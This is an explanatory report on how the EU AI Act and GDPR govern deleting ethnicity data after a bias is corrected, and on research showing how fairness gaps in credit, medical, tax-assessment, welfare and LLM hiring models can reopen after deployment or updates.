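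Deployers have a weaker position than providers under Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal ground for processing any personal data. An organisation needs this ground as well as an exception to the ban on processing special category data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground for providers, because Article 10(2) requires them to check for bias. Deployers cannot claim a legal obligation under Article 4a(2), since it expressly creates none. A private bank would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which means telling applicants about the test and giving them a chance to object. If many object, the remaining sample may no longer be representative, and the bank faces this problem again each time it collects new data. Providers of credit models are in a similar position until December 2027, when their duty under Article 10(2) begins.

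### Duties that continue after release

Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them in use, but it is uncertain whether they may use ethnicity data to do so. Post-market monitoring under Article 72 must establish whether a system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management (Article 9), bias (Article 10) and feedback loops (Article 15(4)).

A provider could argue that it cannot fulfil these duties for ethnic groups without ethnicity data, so Article 4a(1) must cover monitoring too. But a duty to monitor is not an exception from the GDPR's ban on processing special category data. Articles 9, 15 and 72 do not authorise such processing, and Article 4a(1) authorises it only for detecting and correcting bias "in accordance with Article 10(2)".

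Providers have the clearest case for collecting sensitive data again when they substantially modify a high-risk system. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The new assessment covers Article 10, so the provider must again show that it has examined its data sets for bias. Article 4a(1) should then apply as it did the first time.

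The law is less clear about smaller updates. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a continuously learning system if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. A provider that planned for monthly retraining might therefore go years without a new assessment. Deman points out that the Act's definition of testing data, which covers only testing before market launch, conflicts with Article 10(1), which applies its quality criteria "whenever such data sets are used". If that phrase includes data sets used for retraining, each retraining creates a new duty to check for bias and permits the provider to use ethnicity data to do so. If the definition takes precedence, a provider that retrains a system already on the market has a weaker case for using that data.

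Providers have the weakest case for collecting sensitive data again when the model stays the same and only the applicants change. There is no new version to assess or data set to examine, although the gap may have reopened. The company that sold the model must still monitor it but probably may not use ethnicity data. The bank that licensed the model may use the data, though Article 4a does not require it to. If the bank runs a test, condition (d) lets it send the company only the result. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems on the basis of the provider's instructions for use, so the company could perhaps include such a test in its instructions. A bank that built its own model can probably avoid the problem, because it is also a deployer and can rely on Article 4a(2).

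Official guidance could resolve some of these questions. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS announced that the EDPB and the European Commission would issue joint guidelines that year on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. The amending regulation also requires the Commission to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. During the negotiations, Belgium asked the legislators to explain strict necessity in the recitals, but Recital 9 uses the term without explaining it. Portugal asked whether the Commission was considering guidelines on strict necessity.

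### What the bank has to delete

Condition (e) covers "the special categories of personal data", and personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person. The bank must therefore delete the raw ethnicity records, including any copies in separate systems, like the one the Dutch benefits department kept. Pseudonymising the records is not enough, because anyone with the key to the codes can still identify the applicants.

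Removing the codes may not be enough either. Suppose the bank keeps a test file with each applicant's ethnicity, income, postcode and loan amount, but no name or customer number. The bank still has the original loan applications, so it could match many rows to a person by comparing income, postcode and loan amount, and those rows would still be personal data.

The amending regulation also contains a power that could conflict with deletion. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, directly supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and those that form part of very large online platforms. Under Article 75a, the office may order the operator of such a system to retain all data the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The article makes no exception for special category data. If an order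 arrived before a platform had finished correcting a bias, the platform might have to keep its users' ethnicity data under one article and delete them under another. The regulation does not specify which duty prevails.

The bank can normally keep group totals, because recording that a model approved 50 of 100 applicants from group B does not reveal anyone's ethnicity. The bank also needs records of its tests, because condition (f) requires it to document why it had to use ethnicity data, and Deman notes that providers must include bias testing in their technical documentation. Under the amended Article 77, national equality bodies can obtain documentation created under the Act through the authority that supervises the system. Once the bank has deleted the individual records, the group totals may be the only direct evidence of past ethnic gaps.

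Small or frequently updated totals can still identify people. If the number of applicants from a minority rises from 41 to 42 between reports, anyone who knows the one person who joined the sample in between can work out that person's ethnicity. The bank would have to combine small groups or publish less often before it could safely treat such totals as anonymous.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns from data, are harder to classify. If the bank used ethnicity data to retrain its credit model, those data influenced the weights. Deleting the weights would undo the correction, which can hardly be the purpose of a rule that takes effect once the bias has been corrected. Weights usually capture patterns across many people, but models sometimes memorise individual records. If someone could extract an applicant's ethnicity from the weights, the weights would arguably contain special category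 data. Article 4a does not address this. The bank might also have trained a separate model to estimate ethnicity from names and addresses. Even if the bank may keep that model, using it would produce new information about real people, which may itself be special category data.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Van Bekkum points out that a provider needs a representative sample of real people to create them, so it may need the Act's permission for that step. He thinks storage limitation does not prevent the provider from creating such data. The bank could then delete the originals and keep the synthetic records, provided nobody could link them to real applicants. Condition (a) and Article 59 mention synthetic and anonymised data together, as if the two had the same legal status. Van Bekkum calls these passages slips of the pen and considers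 the status of synthetic data an open question.

Keeping synthetic data could also limit the bank's right to collect real data again, because condition (a) allows real ethnicity data only as a last resort. If the bank can test an update on a good synthetic copy of its 2027 applicants, it might not be able to justify a new collection for the update alone. It has a much stronger case if its 2029 applicants differ from those in 2027.

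## Why a corrected model can become unfair again

A fairness gap depends on both the model and the people it assesses, so a change in either can reopen a gap that the bank has closed. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Fairness drift is a change in a fairness gap after deployment. A single shift can change one fairness measure without affecting another, so the risk of deleting ethnicity data depends partly on which measure the bank used to declare the bias corrected.

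### When different people apply

Suppose the corrected model approves 80% of good applicants, those who would repay, both in the majority and in an ethnic minority. Within the minority, it approves 85% of good applicants with long credit histories but only 65% of those with short ones. Three-quarters of the minority's good applicants have long histories, so the average is 80%. The bank then launches an app that attracts younger customers, and the share with long histories falls to a quarter. The minority's true positive rate drops to 70%, although the model's approval rates for good applicants with long and short histories haven't changed.

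A corrected model can become unfair again after a covariate shift, which *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) defines as a change in people's characteristics while the link between those characteristics and the outcome stays the same.

A change in the size of the minority does not by itself change the gap between the groups' selection rates. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group grows from a tenth of the population to half, the overall selection rate falls from 76% to 60%, but the gap stays at 40 percentage points.

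### When fewer people in one group would repay

If half of each group would repay, a fixed model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups treats them equally by two measures. Out of 100 applicants in either group, it approves 40 of the 50 who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would default. Demographic parity holds because both groups have a selection rate of 0.50, and equalised odds holds because they have the same true and false positive rates.

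The share of group B that would repay then falls to 0.3. The model now approves 24 of the 30 who would repay and 14 of the 70 who would default, so group B's selection rate falls to 0.38. Group A's is still 0.50, so the ratio is 0.76, below the 0.8 warning line in the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law. Equalised odds still holds, because neither group's true or false positive rate has changed.

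The model's accuracy has not changed either. It still classifies 80 of every 100 applicants correctly in each group, so a bank that tracks only accuracy would miss the drift. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit model that passes its launch audit, then drifts past the parity threshold while its accuracy holds steady.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result. In the shift they study, the share of people with a given outcome changes, perhaps by different amounts in each group. But within each group, people with the same outcome keep the same mix of characteristics. In lending, this means that group B's defaulters look the same on paper as its earlier defaulters, and there are simply more of them. If the model and its cut-offs also stay fixed, then:

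- Equalised odds survives. A model that satisfied it before the shift satisfies it afterwards, and if there was a gap in the error rates, it stays the same size.
- Demographic parity usually drifts, because the selection rate depends on how many people in the group would repay.
- Predictive parity, the condition that approved applicants repay equally often in each group, can drift too. In the example, 80% of approved applicants in both groups repaid at first, but in group B only 24 of 38 (63%) do so after the shift.

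Demographic parity can hold both before and after such a shift in only two cases. One is a useless model, whose true and false positive rates are equal. The other requires the changes in the two groups to balance exactly:

(change in *r* in A) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in *r* in B) × (TPR − FPR in B),

where *r* is the share that would repay, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the example, *r* would have to fall by the same 20 points in group A.

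Asiaee and Aryan checked this on simulated data. The equalised odds gap, which they calculate as the sum of the gaps in the two rates, stayed at about 3 points however large the shift was. The demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 20 points. They built the simulation to satisfy their assumption, so it confirms the algebra but cannot show how often real populations behave this way.

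The assumption may fail even in cases that seem to fit it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result and suggests possible causes of such a shift. One is new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better, so that doctors diagnose a disease more often in that group. But new criteria might also bring in milder cases, which would change the mix of symptoms among people with the diagnosis. Likewise, a recession can push people with spotless credit records into default.

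After deleting its ethnicity data, a bank that relies on equalised odds cannot confirm that this result makes deletion safe. To check the assumption behind the result, it would need the deleted data to compare old and new defaulters within each ethnic group.

### When the same application no longer means the same thing

Equalised odds fails when the relation between the application data and repayment changes. At the starting point, the model approves 50 of 100 applicants in each group. Rents then rise sharply in districts where many members of group B live. The model does not use rent, so group B's applications look the same as before and it approves the same 50 people, but 10 of the 40 who would have repaid now default.

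| Group B, per 100 applicants | At the start | More defaulters, who look like earlier ones | Same applications, but more people default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| Would default | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Would default, but approved | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 33% |

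After the rent rise, the model still selects half of each group, so demographic parity still holds. Equalised odds does not hold, because the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 75% in group B, and the false positive rate is 20% in A and 33% in B. The model now lends to twice as many people in group B who cannot repay.

Mishler and Dalmasso use the term "concept shift" for a change in the outcomes that go with people's characteristics when the characteristics themselves stay the same. They prove that a concept shift alone cannot affect demographic parity, because selection rates do not depend on outcomes, but that it will generally change error rates.

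In both examples, fewer people in group B would repay. If the bank knew only that, it could not tell which of its fairness measures had failed. Real changes probably combine both kinds of change, in which case both measures could fail.

### Feedback from the bank's own decisions

A bank can also cause the shift through its own decisions. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that a refused applicant loses a chance to build a credit history, and that a lender's model influences who applies in future. If the bank wrongly refuses more people in the minority, next year's minority applicants will have less credit history, and the model may refuse more of them.

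Approving more loan applicants does not always help them, because those who default end up with worse credit scores than before. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a model by Liu and colleagues in which credit scores respond to lending decisions, and measures meant to help a disadvantaged group can harm it in the long run. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of this research is that imposing fairness in every round of decisions may not produce fairness over the whole period. But the long-term effects of decisions are not always bad, and one study that paper cites found that they can remove the usual conflict between fairness measures.

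Lenders' decisions can open a gap in error rates between groups even if the same people apply. Mishler and Dalmasso simulated lenders who used a model to predict whether applicants would become homeowners. The model based its predictions on a random number unrelated to income or sex, so equalised odds held automatically. The lenders then approved more loans for people in the lower-income group with positive predictions. More of these people bought homes, and both error rates fell for that group but not for the other, so equalised odds failed. A supervisor who looked only at the gap would not know that it opened because the lenders had helped the lower-income group.

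Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by what would happen under a fixed decision, for example whether each applicant would become a homeowner without the loan. A model that is fair by such a counterfactual measure stays fair when lenders change how they decide, as long as the applicants and their responses to a loan do not change. But the lender cannot observe what would have happened without the loan to people who got one, so it has to estimate those outcomes.

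A bank's decisions also limit the evidence of drift, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if a bank calculates true positive rates only from the people it approved, the rate is 100% in every group and the gap is always zero, whether or not its decisions are fair.

Their remedy is to predict the missing outcomes. For some fairness measures, they can guarantee that the true gap is within a tolerance if the measured gap and the prediction errors each take up no more than half of it. The condition for equal true positive rates is stricter. In partly simulated tests, their method performed nearly as well as one that had data on every outcome.

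### When developers update the model

An update can undo a correction even if the applicants stay the same. Suppose the bank closed its gap by removing the postcode, and two years later its developers add data on where customers shop. That data carries much of the same information, so adding it in effect undoes the correction. If the bank instead closed the gap by choosing a particular cut-off, recalibrating the model can move many good minority applicants to just below that cut-off, so that the true positive rates are no longer equal.

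Developers cannot rely on balanced training data to keep a corrected model fair. *SWiFT* (2025) tested several ways of fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). Fine-tuning on balanced data improved fairness on some data sets but made the model less fair on others.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) measures the effect of an update by running the old and new models on the same new people and comparing the two gaps. The difference then comes from the update and not from a change in who applied. The bank could easily keep a copy of the old model for this, but it would also need the new applicants' ethnicity.

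Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, show how to do part of this work before deletion. The bank tells an auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor uses the existing test sample to find those with the same demographic parity gap as the current model. An earlier approach required an updated model to give the same answers on the auditor's test cases, which ruled out almost any real update. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor with enough data can find all the matching models in any finite set of candidates, to within a chosen error. A bank could use this list after deleting the data, but it would be valid only for demographic parity and for a population like the sample.

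### Corrections designed to withstand change

Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for keeping demographic parity when repayment rates shift. It adjusts the decisions of a trained model in three steps:

1. Estimate how many people in each group would now repay, using new applications whose outcomes are still unknown. This is possible because, under their assumption, each group's applications are a mixture of two known types, and only the proportions have changed.
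2. Correct each applicant's predicted probability. If the share that would repay falls from 50% to 30%, the odds of repayment in the group fall from 1 to about 0.43, so the method multiplies each person's odds by 0.43. An applicant with a predicted 60% chance of repaying now has a 39% chance.
3. Choose a separate cut-off for each group so that selection rates are equal.

In a simulation, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0 and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Most of the gain came from the new cut-offs, which reduced the gap to 2.3 points without the second step. But a bank that restored demographic parity this way would do much worse on equalised odds, where the gap rose from 2.9 points to about 15 in the simulation.

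The method needs group labels for new applicants, but not their repayment outcomes. In the simulation, about 500 labelled applicants per group were needed to bring the gap below 5 points. The method also needs each applicant's group when the decision is made, so that the right cut-off can be applied. A European bank could not use it for ethnicity, because the Consumer Credit Directive bars ethnicity from the credit assessment.

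Taturyan and colleagues use group labels only in training. They train many models on versions of the data with different shares of each group, then combine them so that the overall selection rate stays near a target whatever the mix. This limits both the gap between groups and the movement in the overall rate. The developer needs to know only a range that the future mix will fall within. But for demographic parity, the guarantee assumes that characteristics and outcomes stay the same within each group, so it does not cover the rise in defaults or the rent increase in the examples above.

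Taturyan and colleagues also tested the method on real census data, training it on California and applying it to 11 other states. It kept the selection rate closer to the target than rival methods did. The rate still varied somewhat with states' racial composition, which they attribute to shifts that did not exactly match their assumption. On another data set, the method lost more accuracy than its rivals when the researchers required very small demographic parity gaps.

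*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest fairness gap in any population within a chosen distance of the test data, without assuming which kind of shift will occur. In 10,000 trials on credit data, this worst-case figure typically exceeded the true gap, as a cautious estimate should. But the auditor has to choose the distance, and a bank does not know how much next year's applicants will differ from this year's.

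No method can avoid making assumptions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this for a simple model in which each decision is a coin toss and the coin may change. A monitor can calculate the average of all past tosses exactly. But if the coin may change in any way at any time, no monitor can reliably estimate the long-run average, because even a coin that has always landed tails may land heads from the next toss onwards.

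### What "corrected" can mean

A bank can therefore show only that a gap is below a stated tolerance, on a stated measure, for a stated population and model version, not that it has corrected a bias for good. For example, it could report that version 3 of its model had true positive rates that differed by less than 3 percentage points between two named groups when tested on applicants from the first half of 2027.

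The bank has to state which population its results describe, because that choice can change the result even when the data and the model are the same. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and frozen models that predicted employment for Black and White people in US census data. When they counted every record equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates by 0.69 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. With either method, the false positive rate for Black people rose. The bank should therefore report each group's rates as well as the gap, because the gap can also shrink when the better-off group does worse.

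A measured gap may fall below the tolerance by chance, so the measurement alone does not show that the model meets it. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that comparing a single number with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. He proposes calculating the smallest gap a test can detect for a group of a given size. If the bank tests too few minority applicants to detect a gap of 3 points, it cannot claim to be within a 3-point tolerance.

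Ceross and Zhu require the whole margin of error to lie within the tolerance before an auditor concludes that an update made no important difference. The same rule would suit a claim that a model has been corrected. They also want the tolerance fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a bank could choose a tolerance that let it declare success, or one that let it delay doing so and keep the data.

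The AI Act covers part of such a statement. Once the high-risk duties apply, providers must document the system's version, the main characteristics of their test data and the metrics they used for potentially discriminatory impacts. But the deletion rule does not define "corrected" by any of these, or by a tolerance. If the bank defined it in these terms, it would know the date on which the bias had been corrected and could delete the data that day. The statement would not cover version 4 of the model, or applicants who differed markedly from those of 2027, so the bank could also tell when it no longer applied. This fits the new-cycle reading of Article 4a, under which the bank may collect new data if it suspects a new bias.

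## What studies of real systems show about fairness over time

Distribution shifts and model updates can reopen a fairness gap, but only data from real systems can show how often they do. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) wrote that hospitals had no agreed methods for dealing with fairness drift. They checked two models in daily use at their own hospital and found both largely stable. A model that predicts readmissions performed consistently over four years, with a possible decline in the last. A model that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour was correct for roughly one in 19 of the patients it flagged. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the same model to a much broader population, and the figure dropped to about one in 136, although it was still about one in 22 among the original kind of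 patient. These figures cover all patients together, so they do not show whether any group fared worse.

### Surgical risk models over eleven years

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) measured drift by group using records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained three models on 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race or ethnicity as inputs. For each quarter from 2014 to 2023, they compared the predictions with actual outcomes for Black and White patients, and for women and men.

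They ran two versions of each model. One never changed. For the other, software checked whether predicted risks still matched actual rates among all patients together. When the match got worse, the software recalibrated the model, adjusting its predicted risks without rebuilding it. It did this twice for deaths, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmissions. The software ignored group differences, as current maintenance methods usually do.

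| Groups and outcome | Measure | Gap in the unchanged model | Gap in the recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients, readmission | Accuracy | Level | Level |
| Black and White patients, pneumonia | Accuracy | Widened | Widened |
| Women and men, readmission | Accuracy | Widened | Returned almost to its starting level |
| Women and men, death | Accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
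| Women and men, pneumonia | Accuracy | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Women and men, pneumonia | Calibration | Narrowed | Level, but wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

The racial comparison is the closer parallel to a bank that has corrected its model, because the racial gaps in accuracy started at 2 percentage points or less. In the readmission model, those gaps stayed level for ten years. The model got worse overall, but similarly for both groups. A hospital that had deleted its race data after the first test would have missed no change on this measure.

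The pneumonia model covered the same patients in the same hospitals, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. The gap in specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, also widened, so the model moved further from equalised odds. A hospital that tested both models in 2013 and found small racial gaps in each would have had no obvious reason to watch one more closely than the other.

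Recalibration improved predictions overall but had mixed effects on fairness. The clearest harm to a fairness measure was in the pneumonia model's calibration for women and men. In the unchanged model, predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the gap narrowed. Recalibration helped men more than women, which left a wider gap than in the unchanged model. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so optimizing overall calibration mostly fits the model to men.

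Whether a model becomes more or less fair over time also depends on the measure used. Over the same ten years, the unchanged pneumonia model became fairer between women and men when measured by calibration, but less fair when measured by accuracy.

The results for women and men are weaker evidence about whether a correction lasts, because nobody had corrected these models. In 2013 the models were already 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women, but the pneumonia model detected a smaller share of women's cases than men's, by 18 points. Women had fewer complications, and Davis and colleagues note that a single cut-off will produce some gaps whenever outcome rates differ between groups.

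Davis and colleagues had every patient's recorded race and no duty to delete it, but this health system still had too few patients for them to monitor smaller racial groups. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had 19,688 operations in the 39 quarters of testing, or about 500 a quarter. At the average pneumonia rate of 2.3%, they would have about 12 cases a quarter, and Native American patients would have about seven. The researchers therefore compared only Black and White patients by race.

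The study has other limits. With so many operations, even a small trend can be statistically significant, and the researchers tested many trends, although they used a stricter threshold than usual (p < 0.01). They applied the models to past records, not live care, so the results do not include feedback from doctors' decisions. They tested recalibration but not retraining.

### Property values in Cook County

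A fairness gap can change even when every output of a system stays the same. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, estimates the value of each home to set its owner's property tax. It reassesses a third of the county each year and keeps each value for three years, while market prices continue to change. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, used this schedule to study a new machine-learning model that replaced simpler regressions, which staff had adjusted by hand. The county applied the new model to Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

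The tax treats owners equally if each home's assessed value is the same share of its market price. In practice, the county had assessed cheap homes at a higher share than expensive ones, a pattern called regressivity. Liu measures it with a price slope, *β*, estimated among homes sold in the same township and quarter:

log(assessed value ÷ sale price) = constant + *β* × log(sale price).

If the slope *β* is zero, cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio of assessed value to price. Otherwise, doubling the price multiplies the ratio by 2^*β*. Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43, so the ratio for a home that sold for $400,000 was about 26% lower than for one that sold for $200,000.

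The 2021 reassessment raised Chicago's slope by 0.216 on average over the next two years, which removed about half of the regressivity. In Liu's example of a $200,000 home and a $543,000 home, the cheaper home's assessed value fell by about 19% relative to the other's. That would save its owner about $660 a year in tax if all of the change came from lowering its assessment. The average error in assessed values fell from 40% to 28%.

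The estimate comes from a comparison with suburbs that had not yet received the new model. Its statistical support is moderate because there are only three areas to compare. The p-value is 0.03 if the calculation accounts for neighbourhood racial composition and 0.08 if it does not. The county also introduced new data and review rules along with the model, so the gain is the combined effect of all these changes.

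Assessments in the southern suburbs were as regressive as Chicago's in 2017, with a slope of −0.46. While the 2017 values were still in force, the slope moved to −0.38, so about a sixth of the regressivity disappeared without any reassessment. Prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, nearly doubling in the cheapest fifth between 2017 and 2022 and rising by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because assessments stayed the same, the ratio of assessed value to price for cheap homes fell towards the ratio for expensive homes.

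The new model brought no detectable gain when it was introduced in the southern suburbs in 2023. For homes sold that year, the old values gave a slope of −0.39 and the new ones −0.43. Price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods had just stalled, so values based on the earlier boom were too high there. In Chicago, where prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had kept growing, the same model set values too low in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest, many of them cheap. The northern suburbs gained little because their old assessments were already fairly accurate.

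So in the southern suburbs, the drift made assessments fairer, but the update did not. Drift can also make assessments less fair. Liu cites earlier research on Detroit, where assessments became sharply regressive because market prices fell faster than assessed values.

The slopes compare cheap and expensive homes, not racial groups. Liu's main racial measure is the share of Black and Hispanic residents in the surrounding area, so a Black owner's home in a mostly white area counts as a home in a white neighbourhood. Before the reform, homes in areas with more minority residents were assessed at a lower fraction of their price than equally priced homes elsewhere. The reform seems to have reduced this difference, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.12), and similar shifts occurred at other reassessments.

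Some regressivity also appears even when assessments are right on average. A home that happens to sell for an unusually high price looks both expensive and under-assessed, which makes the slope more negative. The mix of homes on sale also varies from year to year, which may explain part of the change from −0.46 to −0.38.

Cook County can calculate its price slope from sales records at any time, without sensitive data about the owners. Liu suggests using such figures to decide when to audit. A bank that has deleted its ethnicity data has no comparable public record of how its model treats ethnic groups.

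### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The closest real parallel to the bank is Smart Check, a model the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city found a bias in the model, corrected it, and measured the bias again in live use.

According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which carries an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and gives most of the results:

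- **Before the correction.** The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.
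- **After the correction.** The city changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to Western ones. The rates for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. The city did not try to correct the gender gap.
- **In the live pilot.** In 2023 the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 new applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

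Before the pilot, the city had good reason to think that it had succeeded. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics". In the same entry, the city promised to monitor the model's fairness during the pilot. That monitoring revealed the new gaps within months, and the city ended the project in November 2023.

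It is uncertain whether this was drift. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and early 2022, and the pilot covered only a few months, which may have been unusual. Chance could also explain some of the result. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, roughly the rate in the city's first test. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The gap would be 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the true gap could be zero. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of about 4.1, and chance would be a less likely explanation. These group sizes and rates are invented, but in both examples a 22% difference among 1,600 people is weak evidence of a lasting bias.

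City staff decided whether each flagged application had deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If staff judged cases differently in the pilot, when the consequences were real, the measured gaps could have changed without any change in the model or the applicants.

The model also had a flaw from the start. More than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was probably too low, so the model flagged too many people. The city could have raised the cut-off, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain than the excess flags.

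The figures are not fully reliable. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the original results.

Smart Check is good evidence that a bias correction that works in testing can fail in live use. It is weaker evidence that fairness decays over time, because the city never measured a period in which the live system was fair.

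Parents caring for children full-time were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting also widened that gap. The city had not tested for this, and a narrow test would have missed it. The deletion rule would not have prevented such a test, because parenthood, like sex, is not special category data. Nationality is not on the GDPR's list either, although sorting people into Western and non-Western nationalities comes close to recording their ethnic origin.

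### Retraining on new patients

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated retraining, whose effects neither the veterans study nor Smart Check shows. They used data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each of four data sets into six chronological batches and compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch only, retraining on a random sample of all earlier data, and retraining on all earlier data.

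Here are the average gaps in true positive rates between two groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Never retrained | Latest batch only | Sample of earlier data | All earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Older and younger children | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Higher and lower parental education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Higher and lower household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

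Retraining on a broad range of earlier data narrowed the gap in every row. Retraining on the latest batch alone left larger average gaps than broader retraining for age, education and income, but it produced the smallest gap between girls and boys. Compared with never retraining, it widened only the age gap. These averages only partly support the statement by Bilionis and colleagues that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently made disparities worse.

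Part of a 15-point average gap may be noise. Each data set had between 99 and 181 participants, so a batch split into two equal groups would have about 8 to 15 people in each. With groups that small, chance would produce a gap in most batches even if the model treated both groups equally. The researchers averaged absolute gaps, which are never negative, so these chance gaps would not cancel out. The model was also not very good at the task, with average scores between 0.59 and 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

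The study does show that retraining can reverse the predictions for particular people while group averages barely move, so a fairness gap can hide the change. The researchers called a person's predictions unstable if more than a fifth of them changed from one version to the next. By that definition, 5.4% of children from lower-income households had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6% from higher-income ones. The difference is small, but a bank that compared only approval rates before and after an update would miss this kind of instability.

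### Replacing one language model with another

A company that uses a language model may face a larger change, because the supplier can replace the whole model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same hiring task to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created pairs of job candidates who were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Each model answered yes or no to whether each candidate should be invited to a phone interview. Each model was tested on 24,024 pairs, based on about 6,000 real job advertisements.

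OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no detectable racial gap. Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Four of the newer models had no detectable gap, and the others favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3 points, although two of those results were not statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. The gender gap also reversed, from 1.92 points in favour of men in GPT-3.5-turbo to a preference for women in most newer models.

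These comparisons are between products, not successive versions of one product, because the models differ in size as well as age. Size can make a large difference. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points, whereas its much larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no detectable racial gap. Only one model represents 2023, and the researchers used the same wording of the instructions throughout. The results show that switching models can change or reverse a bias, but they are weaker evidence of a steady trend.

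One likely cause is post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations and compared models before and after this stage. Post-training drove the differences in treatment, which favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. A supplier could therefore reduce one bias and increase another in the same update, and a company that tested only for race would not notice an increase in bias against disabled candidates.

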